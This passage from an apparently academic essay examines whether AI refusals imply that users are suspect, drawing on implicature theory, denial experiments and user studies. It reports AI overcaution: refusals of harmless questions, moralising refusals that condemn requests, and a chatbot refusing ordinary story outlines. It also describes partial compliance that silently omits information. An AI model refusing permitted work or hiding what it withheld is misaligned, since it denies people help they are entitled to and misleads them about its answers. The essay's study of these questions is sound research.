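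Grice's test covers only whether the words are consistent and, at most, what the speaker is committed to, but withdrawing a commitment can still help the carer. If the assistant tells her that there is nothing wrong with her question, and the company later suspends her account for asking it, she can quote that sentence in her complaint even if she never believed it.

### Who does the cancelling

Walczak would leave even commitment out of the test, because he thinks only theorists, not speakers, cancel meanings. He is defending the test against linguists, including Alessandro Capone, who apply it to people talking to each other.

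Suppose someone asks whether Karen is ready to leave for the airport, and a friend answers, "Karen is ready." The friend didn't mention the airport, but can't then say that Karen isn't ready to leave for it. According to Capone, the hearer had to fill in the airport to make sense of the answer, so taking it out would leave the answer not making sense again.

Burton-Roberts (2010), in *Cancellation and Intention*, makes a similar objection about intentions and extends it to implicatures. If a speaker meant to suggest something and did so, no later words can undo that. If he didn't mean to, there was no implicature to cancel, and his later words only clear up a misunderstanding, which Burton-Roberts calls clarification. In one of his examples, Max asks Ann whether she ever speaks to Charles, and she replies, "I never speak to plagiarists." She could add, without contradicting herself, that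 she isn't suggesting Charles is a plagiarist. But she had no other reason to answer that way, so her suggestion would be as plain as before. Burton-Roberts's students often objected that Ann couldn't cancel it. He used to answer by explaining Grice's definition again, but later decided this was inadequate.

He makes an exception for suggestions that a phrase carries no matter who says it. For example, "three children" ordinarily suggests no more than three. Even these suggestions are harder to take back if the speaker chose the words himself. If Ann asks Bill whether he has three children, he can easily say, "Yes, and in fact I have four," but if she asks how many he has, "Three, and in fact I have four" sounds odd.

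Walczak replies to such objections that the test is a diagnostic tool, so neither the conversation nor the speaker's intentions are relevant. He is probably right about what the test is for, since Grice used it to classify meanings.

But Burton-Roberts comes closer to describing the carer's situation. Like Ann's suggestion, the suggestion that the carer's question was wrong depends on the setting. By his argument, then, a developer who never meant to accuse her has nothing to cancel and can only clarify. Clarifying usually takes more than a denial. In another of his examples, Ann calls "that fellow's playing" lamentable, and Bill agrees that it is cruelty to cellos. Ann replies, "Not the cellist – the trombonist!" If she had stopped after "Not the cellist", Bill still wouldn't have known whom she meant.

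Kapogianni (2018), in *Ironic implicature strength and the test of explicit cancellability*, avoids Burton-Roberts's dilemma by starting from the hearer's interpretation. A hearer can reasonably infer a suggestion that the speaker never intended, which she calls a potential implicature. The speaker can cancel it after the hearer has drawn it, or beforehand if he anticipates it. Kapogianni also thinks that researchers can measure how acceptable an attempt to cancel sounds.

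She had 30 speakers of British English read short dialogues and rate the last line from 1 (totally unacceptable) to 7 (totally acceptable). In one dialogue, John says it is really hot in here, Mary offers to turn off the heating, and John answers that he didn't mean he wanted her to. Lines like this, which took back an ordinary implicature, averaged 4.39. Lines that took back nothing, such as "Thank you", averaged 6.65, and those that contradicted what the speaker had said or presupposed, such as "But it's not hot in here", averaged 1.66. Some suggestions were harder to withdraw, such as the one John makes when he complains about "the beloved unbearable Harley-Davidson riders". Lines like his follow-up, in which he insists that he finds them lovable, averaged 3.05.

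A cancellation that passes Grice's test can therefore sound only moderately acceptable to ordinary readers. Kapogianni told her participants that "acceptable" meant making sense, so their ratings don't show whether they believed John.

### What a refusal means and what it is evidence of

In his 1957 essay *Meaning*, Grice distinguished two kinds of meaning. Spots on a child's skin mean measles whether or not anyone intends them to, and it makes no sense to say that they mean measles but the child doesn't have it. He called this natural meaning. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full because the conductor uses them to tell people so, and he may be mistaken. This is non-natural meaning, and implicatures belong to it. A frown can have either kind. Someone who frowns deliberately is telling the onlooker that he is displeased, while a spontaneous frown is a sign that he is.

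A refusal can have both kinds of meaning at once. As a message, it conveys whatever the speaker intended. It is also evidence of how the system classified the carer's request, because the assistant answers most questions and something made it refuse this one. If a man says he didn't mean anything by his frown, he takes back a message. But if he frowned because he was annoyed, the onlooker has already learned that he was annoyed, and the disclaimer doesn't change that.

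Odermatt and Oswald (2026), in *On the plausibility of denials*, note that people hold speakers to what they communicate and also to the states of mind their words seem to reveal. If a colleague says he has grading to do, he may be telling his friends that he can't come to lunch, and they can ask whether he meant that. If he says he would never drive a BMW, they might ask whether this indicates that he dislikes Germany. "I didn't mean to say that I dislike Germany" would be a poor answer, since nobody thought he was trying to say it. The carer may likewise want to know whether the refusal indicates that something about her question looked suspicious, and "I don't mean to imply that your request is wrong" doesn't tell her.

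It is also unclear whose intention such a sentence describes. The model writes it, but people disagree about whether a language model intends anything, and the model may have no information about why the system refused. The developer has intentions, but they concern kinds of request, and probably nobody at the company has read the carer's question. If she wants to hold someone to the reassurance, the developer's intention is the one that counts, because a company can keep or break a promise.

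A refusal can be evidence that the user was classified as suspicious, whatever the model or the developer intended. Suppose a separate filter screens the carer's question, scores it as likely to come from a poisoner, and instructs the model to decline. The model has not assessed her, and the developer never wanted to insult anybody. "We don't mean to imply that your request is wrong" is then sincere, even though her suspicion about how the system classified her is correct.

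### How far a reassurance should change her mind

The strength of this evidence depends on how often the assistant refuses requests it judges suspect and how often it refuses other requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people ask about chemicals and the assistant judges 100 of the requests suspect. It refuses 90 of those 100 and, because of mistakes and blanket rules, 90 of the other 900. Half of the 180 refused requests are therefore ones it judged suspect, so a refusal alone raises the chance that a user's request was judged suspect from 10% to 50%.

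Now suppose the assistant adds a reassurance to some refusals. If it does so equally often for suspect and other requests, the chance remains 50%. The same is true if a developer adds the same reassurance to every refusal.

A reassurance lowers the chance that the assistant suspects a user's request only if the assistant reassures users whose requests it suspects less often than the others it refuses. If there are 90 users in each group, and it reassures 30% of the suspect group (27 people) and 90% of the other (81 people), then 27 of the 108 reassured users are in the suspect group, and the chance falls from 50% to 25%. But a model might have learned to reassure users mainly when a request looks delicate. If it reassures 50% of the suspect group (45 people) and 20% of the other (18 people), the reassurance raises the chance to 71%.

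| Suspect requests: refusals with a reassurance | Other requests: refusals with a reassurance | Chance of suspicion after a reassurance | Chance of suspicion after a refusal without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 90% | 25% | 88% |
| 50% | 20% | 71% | 38% |

The last column shows a drawback of making the reassurance informative. When the assistant mostly reserves it for people it doesn't suspect, its absence becomes strong evidence of suspicion, and nine people whose requests the system classified as harmless don't get it. If the assistant refuses all 1,000 people, as an agency does with a Glomar reply, a refusal leaves the chance at 10%, and no reassurance is needed.

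These figures assume that the system classifies each request as either suspect or not, that the user knows the rates and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, and that nothing distinguishes her request from the rest. The carer would probably object to the last assumption. She might think that a question as ordinary as hers had only a 1% chance of being classified as suspect, in which case the refusal would raise that chance only to about 8%. The figures also give only the chance that the system classified her request as suspect, and the system can be wrong about her.

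When an assistant refuses fewer innocent requests by mistake, a user has better grounds for reading a refusal as a sign of suspicion. If the assistant refuses only 1% of the requests it doesn't suspect, rather than 10% of them, a refusal raises the chance that it suspects the request from 10% to 91%. The selective reassurance that brought this chance down to 25% would then bring it down only to 77%.

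The carer doesn't know these rates and has to guess. If she thinks the assistant would never reassure someone it suspected, the sentence will comfort her even when the developer attaches it to every refusal. But that comfort depends on a false belief about how the assistant works, and it may disappear when she sees the same sentence in a refusal sent to a colleague.

### Whether hearers accept a denial

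Mazzarella distinguishes possible denials from plausible ones. The driver's denial is possible because his words are consistent with it. For a denial to be plausible, the hearer must be able to believe that the speaker expected her to understand him differently. A full denial therefore usually has two parts, "I didn't mean to suggest that" and "I only meant this".

She illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. An estate agent is showing houses to a couple whose race or sexual orientation differs from that of most people in the neighbourhood, and asks whether they would feel more comfortable somewhere "more … transitional". When they accuse her of bigotry, she says she only meant that the area is full of families with young children, so they might find fewer people to socialise with. The couple can go back over the conversation and see that her question would have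 made sense if she had meant this. Her reputation also matters, because people more readily believe a speaker who has been reliable before. "This doesn't imply your request is wrong" contains only the first part of a denial, and a carer who is new to the assistant has little experience of its reliability.

To test how much the alternative meaning matters, Odermatt and Oswald had 99 people read 16 dialogues in which a character denies having suggested something and says they meant something else. The alternative was plausible in some versions and implausible in others. Odermatt, Paz Schmid and Oswald (2026) give one of the plausible versions in *Deniability in ARgumentation and LINGuistics*. A sibling complains, "You are always the one deciding who does what chore", and the other asks whether they mean the division is unfair. The first sibling denies this and explains that they would like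 to decide sometimes.

Participants rated how well the new meaning justified the denial, whether the speaker was in good faith and how plausible the denial was, each on a scale from 1 to 6. All three ratings were higher when the new meaning was plausible, and the correlations between them were above 0.77. In a second experiment, some denials came with a remark such as "Sorry that I gave you this impression" instead of a new meaning. Readers were then less inclined to think that the speaker was giving a reason or trying to convince anyone. An assistant that says "Sorry if this sounds judgemental" after a bare refusal would similarly be apologising for an impression without offering another meaning.

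A denial can also be less convincing if the alternative meaning it offers is implausible. American Eagle ran an advertisement that punned on "jeans" and "genes", and some viewers thought it promoted eugenics. The company answered that the campaign "is and always was about the jeans". Odermatt and Oswald point out that the advertisement had said these were passed from parent to offspring, which is true only of genes.

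In the experiments about Tommy and the laundry room, his denial changed what readers thought he had meant but not how much they blamed him. Readers also revised their interpretation when they learned that he hadn't been doing his washing, before he had denied anything. Learning a fact can therefore have some of the same effect as hearing a denial. If the carer learns that a colleague received the same refusal, she may reconsider what hers meant without any reassurance from the assistant.

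Denials sometimes reduce blame. In one study, 387 people each read a story in which somebody breaks a commitment he had only implied. For instance, a barman says that he'll finish a cocktail "and change the keg", which suggests that he will do them in that order. When the speakers later denied having said this, readers blamed them less if the suggestion had been weak or had depended entirely on the context. The denial made no difference if the context had made the suggestion strong, as when a queue of customers at the bar makes the order matter more, or if the suggestion was closely tied to a word such as "and".

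By this standard the developer's position is fairly good, because the suggestion in a refusal depends on context and the carer can think of other explanations. But the experimenters also asked readers how much they would mistrust the speaker in future, and neither the denial nor the strength of the suggestion reliably affected their answers. If the developer wants the carer to keep asking about safety, her trust matters more than her willingness to forgive.

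A denial can succeed socially without changing anyone's beliefs. *Non-Epistemic Deniability* argues that speakers can have deniability even when the audience knows what they did, because social norms forbid anyone to acknowledge it. A user who answered a courteous reassurance with "You think I'm a poisoner" would feel she was making a scene. If complaints fall after a developer adds reassurance to its refusals, fewer users may feel accused, or users may feel just as accused but not say so.

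### Corrections that people remember and don't use

A hearer who accepts a correction may still reason from the information it corrected. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, a term from a 1994 paper by Johnson and Seifert. In one of their experiments, students read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. Some were told that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in a closet there, and then read a correction saying the closet had been empty. Others were told only that it was empty. Both groups remembered the messages about equally well, but those who had read about the paint were more likely to mention it when they explained the fire.

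People who received the correction immediately drew as many inferences from the false information as people who received it later. A developer therefore can't assume that a reassurance will work better if it comes in the same reply as the refusal.

Whether the false information explained anything mattered more. In a conference paper, Johnson and Seifert report that people kept using discredited information if it gave the event a cause, but not if the account mentioned the same material only incidentally. In the 1994 experiments, the effect also shrank when readers learned of a replacement cause. *The continued influence effect and situation models* supports a similar explanation, in which people build a mental model of an event and have trouble updating it. Removing the cause leaves a gap in the model, and people may prefer a complete account that is wrong to one with a gap. The carer's suspicion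 explains why the assistant refused, so it should be hard to remove without a replacement explanation.

More recent work suggests that the effect is real but smaller than it first seemed. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It’s false, but I keep thinking*, repeated the warehouse experiment online with 44 French speakers. They asked six questions about the fire, and participants divided ten points among four possible answers to each. Those who had read about the paint and cylinders gave an average of 21.7 points out of 60 to the answers connected with these items. The other group gave 15.8, close to the 15 that an even division would produce. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 in the original experiment.

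An earlier online version found no difference between the groups. But its control group read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and cylinders had been empty, so the correction itself introduced the false idea. The researchers who ran it thought that merely mentioning these items had influenced people. Laurent and colleagues object that the correction may instead have worked in both groups.

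*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that misinformation continues to influence people even when they remember the retraction well, so forgetting doesn't fully explain the effect. Warning people beforehand with a detailed description of the effect reduced it but didn't eliminate it. A developer could try something similar by explaining in advance that people often read disapproval into refusals when there is none.

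The evidence is weaker for beliefs about people. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments, each with about 300 participants, for *Did he or didn't he?* Participants read 27 mostly dull statements about a man called John. For some participants, one statement accused him of something bad, and some of them also read a later statement withdrawing it. When the accusation was that he had an affair with his best friend's wife or cut down his neighbours' chestnut tree, participants who read the retraction liked him about as much as those who never read the accusation. When the accusation was that he kicked his dog in the head, about a fifth of the damage to his likeability remained after the retraction. Together, the three experiments didn't settle whether retracted accusations have a lasting effect.

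Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that a withdrawn accusation may last longer if it fits what people already believe. In earlier studies, corrected allegations still harmed politicians from the party participants opposed, and a mistaken diagnosis of mental illness still affected how people judged a patient. A user who already expects companies to distrust people like her may hold on to her suspicion for the same reason.

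The carer's belief is partly an explanation of an event and partly an impression of what the assistant thinks of her, so both lines of research apply to it. The first gives more reason to expect the belief to last. But in these experiments the correction usually came from a source with no obvious reason to mislead anyone, whereas the carer's correction comes from the assistant whose opinion of her is in doubt.

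The experimenters also knew that their corrections were true within the story, so anyone who kept blaming the paint was mistaken. But a user may reasonably still feel suspected after a reassurance. If the assistant gives the same reassurance to everyone it refuses, she is right not to change her estimate of how likely it is that the assistant suspects her.

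## What studies of users have found

Researchers who study AI refusals have seldom asked users what they think a refusal meant, though asking the carer this would be the simplest way to learn whether she feels accused. They usually ask how satisfied or frustrated people are. The answers leave little doubt that people dislike bare refusals, but whether anyone felt accused is much harder to tell.

### Refusals with and without a reason

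*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways for a language model to deny a request in two studies, one about the model's technical limits and one about policies that restrict its answers. The baseline denial was brief and gave no reason, and the others were factual, opinionated or diverting. Participants rated the baseline significantly more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

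*Beyond Compliance* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used the same three alternatives in a study of creative writers, with very different instructions to the chatbot for each. In a factual refusal, the chatbot had to explain only that an AI lacks the capabilities to do the task as a human would. In an opinionated one, it had to explain why asking an AI for this was inappropriate and what the user was missing. In a diverting one, it had to suggest three things to do instead.

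An opinionated refusal would come close to stating the unwanted inference to the carer outright. A diverting refusal could send her to the labels without giving a reason, so the popularity of this style is better evidence for directing people to other help than for explaining refusals. None of the four styles includes reassurance.

Zheng and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 480 people in the United States. Each participant put two ready-made questions to each of four chatbots and rated the responses, for 3,840 rated responses in all. The questions sounded neutral, and one was close to the carer's: "What are some interesting experiments with household chemicals?" Participants also read a motive to adopt, which for this question was either that of a science teacher planning safe demonstrations or that of someone who wanted to cause dangerous reactions at home.

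OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the responses in advance, following a definition and a sample for each kind. The sample bare refusal was "I can't answer that." The sample refusal with an explanation was "I cannot assist with that because providing such information could potentially enable harmful activities." In a redirection, the model declined to give specifics and offered general resources on a safer topic. In partial compliance, it discussed the subject in general terms without saying that it had left anything out. Every participant saw each of these once and a full answer four times.

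The table gives the average rating of a full answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and how far above or below that the other responses were rated.

| Rating | Full answer | Bare refusal | Explained refusal | Redirection | Partial compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.38 | −3.68 | −3.08 | −2.79 | −1.42 |
| Ethical appropriateness | 5.96 | −2.36 | −1.45 | −1.71 | −0.62 |
| Satisfaction | 5.52 | −3.45 | −2.68 | −2.74 | −1.41 |
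| Willingness to use again | 5.49 | −2.98 | −2.19 | −2.25 | −1.21 |
| Transparency | 5.35 | −2.63 | −1.10 | −1.77 | −0.94 |
| Frustration | 2.30 | +2.85 | +2.31 | +2.27 | +1.11 |
| Disturbance | 1.88 | +1.58 | +1.20 | +1.10 | +0.26 |

Adding a reason to a refusal helped on all seven measures, but by very different amounts. It helped most on transparency, or how open the chatbot seemed about its decision on what to disclose, where it recovered 1.53 points. It helped least on disturbance, or whether people felt personally bothered, hurt or distressed by how the chatbot had handled the request. Disturbance, the measure closest to whether people felt accused, fell by only 0.38 points, about a quarter of what a bare refusal had caused. But the sample reason, about possible harm, was a justification, and an excuse such as a lack of information might have worked better.

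If refusals upset people by seeming to accuse them, innocent people should mind more than guilty ones. The regression results from Zheng and colleagues fit this prediction. A bare refusal disturbed people with innocent motives about 0.3 points more than people with harmful ones, and the innocent group also judged it about 1.1 points less appropriate. When the refusal came with a reason, these gaps were about 0.2 and 0.6. Zheng and colleagues report the reverse, that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals, but they base this on only one set of terms in their regression. The figures given here also include a term that adds a penalty whenever the chatbot's treatment doesn't match the motive, as when it refuses an innocent request.

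This could be because innocent people felt wrongly accused, but it could also be because a teacher has a better claim to an answer than a vandal does. No participant had a question of their own refused. Participants imagined a motive that the researchers had written for them, and someone who has just read that she is a science teacher has little reason to wonder whether her question was improper.

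### Moral reasons and missing information

Users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models, type their own requests, read responses from two models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, all single exchanges. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the rest with about 88% accuracy.

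Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons. Technical refusals, in which the model lacked some ability or information, won 16%, and ethical refusals won 8%. When the other model answered normally, technical refusals won 13% and ethical refusals won 4%. The gap remained after Pasch controlled for which models were competing and the length of their responses.

Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can feel as if the system is evaluating the user's intent. Some of those voters may well have felt judged, but the labels make this hard to establish. A refusal was labelled ethical if the model's motive seemed ethical, whether or not the model stated it. The example given is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", in reply to a question about hacking a computer. The 8% therefore covers refusals that gave no reason as well as those that gave a moral one, so it doesn't show how users react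 to a moral reason.

The refusals also responded to different kinds of requests. If a user asks for the current gold price and one model refuses because it has no live data, another model that gives a figure may have made it up, so the refusal can be the better response. But when one model refuses to write an edgy joke and the other writes one, the user can see that the refusal was avoidable. Ethical refusals could lose more often for this reason alone, without anyone feeling accused. Pasch acknowledges that the votes don't show why people preferred one response to another.

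Some of the smaller results concern how to word a refusal. Ethical refusals won more often when they were longer, by about nine percentage points for each standard deviation of length. This may be because longer refusals have more room for reasons and alternatives, but people who compare chatbot responses tend to favour the longer one anyway. Length made no reliable difference to technical refusals, perhaps because "I have no live data" is a complete explanation. Refusals closer in meaning to the request also did slightly better, which weakly supports writing "I can't tell you which products are dangerous to mix" rather than "I can't help with that".

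Users also penalised ethical refusals more when the request looked harmless. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 30% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal. These refusals won 11% of the time when the prompt was flagged and 7% when it was not. The tool would almost certainly not have flagged the carer's question.

In an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) used only reasons that put no blame on the user. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 general-knowledge questions each, with replies that were true, false or refusals. One group saw no refusals. The others saw either two or four, with or without a reason. Refusals without a reason read "I'm unable to answer that question." Those with a reason added "as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" or "as I found conflicting information."

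Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. When refusals were rare, giving a reason raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When refusals were frequent, the increase was only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not significant. The two reasons worked about equally well, but even the highest of these averages is below 2, so participants were still dissatisfied with refusals that gave a reason. Reasons may have helped less when refusals were frequent because "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" is less convincing the second or third time.

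These refusals can't have implied much fault, since few people would think they had done wrong by asking a general-knowledge question, and the stated reasons were about what the AI could find. Yet the reasons raised satisfaction by more than half a point when refusals were rare. People evidently like to know why they aren't getting an answer, even when the refusal doesn't seem to accuse them. So when a reason makes other refusals more satisfying, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, that doesn't necessarily mean people have stopped feeling accused.

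Qin and colleagues had GPT-4o refuse ordinary requests from writers, such as one for three story outlines, to see whether this would make them reflect on how much they relied on AI. GPT-4o told one writer that asking an AI for complete outlines was inappropriate because it "diminishes the creative process". The 22 participants wanted different things from a refusal, and their reactions depended on the stage of the work, their beliefs about good writing and the role they gave the AI. A moral reason may therefore strike one user as sound advice and another as an insult, so it is risky for a developer who doesn't know the user's views.

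### Partial help and the appearance of openness

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, partial compliance did better than any refusal on all seven ratings. It reduced satisfaction less than half as much as a bare refusal did and caused hardly any disturbance. But many participants apparently took partial compliance for a rather thin answer. When participants rated how far the chatbot had complied with the request, they put partial compliance only 1.34 points below a full answer, compared with 4.18 points below for a bare refusal.

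Participants rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than the explained refusal, although only the explained refusal admitted that the chatbot was withholding something. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but a reply that hides an omission should have scored much lower than one that admits it. Participants didn't know what the chatbot had left out, so they could judge only how open it seemed.

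The experiment had no condition in which the chatbot gave general information and also said what was missing. Redirection came closest, since the chatbot declined openly before offering related material. Participants were about as satisfied with redirection as with an explained refusal, but much less satisfied than with partial compliance. It is unclear how much of that last difference came from admitting the refusal, because the redirections also pointed to safer topics and might have contained less of what people wanted.

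The votes in Chatbot Arena suggest that users can tolerate an honest reservation if they also get an answer. Pasch counted responses that stated an ethical concern but still attempted the task. In one, the chatbot said it did not encourage gambling and then supplied the betting formulas. These responses beat ordinary answers 27% of the time, compared with 4% for ethical refusals. The carer would presumably accept a sentence about toxic gas if the list of products to keep apart followed it.

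### What users took refusals to mean

The study that came closest to asking users what a refusal implied was *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which was about mental health. The researchers surveyed 53 people in the United States, 32 who had used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. Only 13 of the users had met a refusal while seeking support. The researchers then interviewed ten professionals and six users, so most of what follows comes from a few people.

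According to Tang and colleagues, users often read the wording of a refusal as a signal of whether they were at fault for triggering it, rather than taking it literally. One woman said she had felt shame when an assistant told her that she was bringing up something inappropriate, and that many users experienced such messages as "shaming and blaming us". She had actually drawn the carer's inference, though in her case the assistant had nearly stated it.

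Another user had drawn a similar inference from much milder words. When he chatted about how alcohol tired him more now than when he was young, the assistant replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. By the standards of the workplace research, this is a good refusal because it pleads inability and offers an alternative. But he felt that the assistant was no longer on his side, and he began to wonder how somebody might use the information he had given it. The obvious advice to see a doctor made him feel infantilised, as the assistant had treated him as a patient when he was only making conversation. An excuse can evidently fail if it shows that the assistant has misunderstood the request.

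A third user had been thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when the assistant told her, "I can't break curses for you," which she hadn't asked it to do. Advocates of short refusals worry about this sort of reply. The user also described an offer to talk about fiction instead as insulting, and she attributed such replies to Western assumptions about religion.

The users preferred refusals that were about the system's limits. The woman who had felt shame praised Replika, a companion chatbot, for saying, "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic," which she said felt more positive. The reply attributes the refusal to a shortcoming of the chatbot that may be temporary, without denying that she has done anything wrong. The user with the prayer similarly suggested that the assistant say it can make mistakes and doesn't want them to hurt her. Her wording gives a reason and expresses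 goodwill, much like the reply that supporters of explained refusals would write to the carer.

This is weak evidence for any particular wording. The Replika example is one user's recollection of one product, and nobody tested its wording against another under the same conditions. The interviewers also showed participants six design recommendations drawn from the survey, which may have prompted some of their preferences.

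The same woman had come to prefer blunt refusals to soft ones, which change the subject without openly declining. She thought soft refusals might feel gentler to newcomers, but she had learned to recognise their stock phrases. She called soft refusals "camouflaged" because they made it hard to work out what was going on, and they spoiled the voice she had come to rely on for support. Blunt refusals had shamed her, but she chose them because she at least knew that something she said had triggered the refusal. A single rating of how much she liked each refusal could not have recorded both reactions.

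Understanding a refusal doesn't always take away the hurt, either. One man wanted help during an online quarrel and felt "kind of betrayed" when the assistant declined, even though he knew it was only a machine following safety protocols. That explanation implied nothing about him, but he was upset because he had expected the assistant to take his side. This is a problem for developers who hope that a general rule will reassure people.

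These judgements can change over time. A user who had been angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help later decided that it had been right. In the survey, users and professionals rated the effects of refusals on a scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average was 3.49 out of 7 for the first few hours and 4.07 for the longer term. Both figures are close to the middle of the scale, although Tang and colleagues took most of the scenarios from news stories and Reddit posts, where bad experiences are overrepresented. The larger experiments collected ratings immediately after each reply, so they couldn't detect later changes of mind.

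It is also unclear how far these findings apply to the carer. Some of these users thought of the assistant as a friend, and they met refusals while grieving or in distress. The carer, who is asking about bleach, has less at stake and may not mind a reply that would have hurt them. But like the man who was chatting about alcohol, she had no idea that the subject was sensitive until the assistant declined.

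In a much larger sample, Nahar and colleagues found that people did not draw the more favourable inference that an AI which sometimes refuses is more careful, and so more trustworthy when it does answer. Participants who saw refusals rated the other answers no more accurate, and thought the AI no more confident in them, than participants whose system had never refused. They took each refusal as a sign of uncertainty about that one question. A developer who hopes that users will see an occasional refusal as good judgement will probably have to tell them so.

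In the same experiment, participants estimated how confident the AI was in each reply, including refusals. Giving a reason made rare refusals more satisfying, but it didn't reliably change how confident they thought the AI was. If Nahar and colleagues had measured only satisfaction, they might have concluded that reasons work by making the AI seem more confident in its refusal.

### Why satisfaction is a poor substitute

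No published study appears to have tested a reassurance such as "this doesn't imply your request is wrong" by itself on users of an AI system, or to have asked a large group of them what they thought a refusal implied. Zheng and colleagues asked ten questions after every response, but none was about what a refusal implied. Li and colleagues summarise the earlier research on how users experience refusals and mention neither kind of study.

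The nearest comparison is with apologies for mistakes. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked people to choose between rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from a chatbot that had made a mistake, and to say why. When people chose the explanatory apology, about 51% said they appreciated the explanation, and 16% said it showed human-like empathy. So some people find warmth in a good explanation, and giving a reason may partly reassure them. But a chatbot that apologises for a mistake admits fault, so the user has no reason to fear that she was at fault, which is the fear a reassurance is meant to remove.

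Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for direct evidence of what people inferred from a refusal, because they depend heavily on whether people got an answer. Nahar and colleagues' participants were almost two points more satisfied, on a five-point scale, with answers than with refusals. They were only about three-quarters of a point more satisfied with true answers than with false ones, and they preferred false answers to refusals even though they could tell, on average, that the false answers were less accurate. Such ratings are unlikely to reveal something as slight as a suspicion of disapproval.

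Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant refuses 100 people. Sixty feel accused and rate the refusal 2 out of 5, and the other 40 rate it 3, for an average of 2.4. Adding a useful link raises every rating by one point, so the average becomes 3.4, but 60 people still feel accused. Adding a reassurance instead convinces 30 of the 60, who then rate the refusal 3. The average rises only to 2.7, although half as many people feel accused. A developer who looked only at satisfaction would keep the link and drop the reassurance.

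Satisfaction ratings can mislead about whether a refusal implied something bad about the user. If the carer decides that the assistant knows nothing about chemicals, she may give it the lowest rating without feeling accused. Another user might receive a courteous refusal with three helpful suggestions, rate it highly, and still come away thinking that decent people don't ask about such things.

In a better experiment, participants would ask harmless questions that they really wanted to ask, and the assistant would refuse with a reason, a reassurance, both, or neither. The researchers would then ask, "Why do you think the assistant replied like that?", and let people answer in their own words. They would have to ask this before using any rating scale, because asking people whether they felt accused could give them the idea, as an unprompted denial sometimes does. Afterwards, they would ask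 separately whether the assistant seemed to disapprove of the request and whether it seemed to suspect the person who made it.

Researchers should also check what people do next, for example by giving participants access to the assistant for another week and counting how many come back with a similar question.

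## Which reasons models give, and whether they are true

Anyone who ran that experiment would have to choose a reason for the assistant to give. "Because it would be wrong to explain this" and "because I have no reliable information" both explain the refusal, but an assistant that gives the first reason tells the carer what a reassurance is meant to deny.

Real refusals differ just as widely. *SpecEval* compares three models' replies to a user who wanted to deceive a marketing manager by posing as a recruiter. GPT-4.1 wrote only "Sorry, I can't assist with that request". Claude 3.7 apologised, said that it "cannot and will not" help, and began a numbered list of what the user was describing, with identity impersonation first. Gemini 2 opened by calling the request dangerous and unethical.

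### The reasons in 2,461 refusals

Li and colleagues tested 12 models, which they counted as 16 because they ran four both with and without extended reasoning. Each of the 16 received 200 prompts from 14 categories of harm, including violent crime, hate, elections and specialised advice. The models complied fully or partly with 21% of the 3,200 requests, and providers' filters blocked another 2%. Nearly all the rest, 2,461 replies, were refusals in the model's own words. Of these, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited policy and 1% cited inability.

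Most of the bare refusals came from three older models, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Without those models, the share of bare refusals falls to 9% and the share of ethical reasons rises to 84%. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason 92% of the time. Models therefore hardly ever give the excuses that worked best in the workplace studies, a rule or a lack of ability.

An ethical reason doesn't have to condemn the user. Li and colleagues count "I can't help with content that humiliates or degrades someone" as ethical, although it only describes a kind of content. They record separately whether a reply takes a negative stance, meaning that it explicitly presents the request or the intention behind it as wrong. Based on their rates for each model, about 62% of all the refusals did so. A reassurance would have contradicted any of those refusals.

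The refusals rarely included anything like reassurance. The closest category is praising, thanking or agreeing with the user, and one of its sample phrases is that there is nothing wrong with what the user is proposing. Fourteen of the 16 models did any of these in at most 5% of their refusals. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 25%, but it also took a negative stance in 88%, so at least 13% of its refusals did both.

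A safety classifier had labelled every prompt in the study unsafe, so the carer's question would not have been included. Models that called a request harmful were therefore often right, and a reassurance would often have been false. Li and colleagues tested no users, so they can't say whether anyone felt ashamed or accused. Another model, GPT-5.5, sorted the refusals, though it agreed with human coders about the reason in 72 of 77 test cases.

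### Fewer apologies, and concern that accuses

Chatbots' refusals used to combine an apology with moral instruction. Zappavigna (2025) analysed the language of such refusals in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* and found that they tend to raise the stakes after the apology, advising users about what is "important" and "not appropriate".

Models have since largely stopped apologising when they refuse, but they still use moral language. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in over 90% of their refusals, while those released by early 2026 did so in 0–4%. Over the same period, OpenAI's models used more moral language. GPT-4o took a negative stance in 4% of its refusals and GPT-5.3 in 61%, even though OpenAI's published guidance had warned against judgemental refusals. It is unclear whether the company intended this, or whether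 models trained to explain themselves just give moral reasons when a request is harmful.

Losing the apology may not matter much. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz point out that people apologise to express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust. They argue that chatbots only echo what people say and are probably not the kind of agent that can apologise at all. If so, "I'm sorry" was never quite honest, and removing it makes a refusal blunter but no less truthful. But Li and colleagues found that the models didn't consistently replace it with anything else. For example, none of them ever hedged a refusal, as people do with "I don't think I can".

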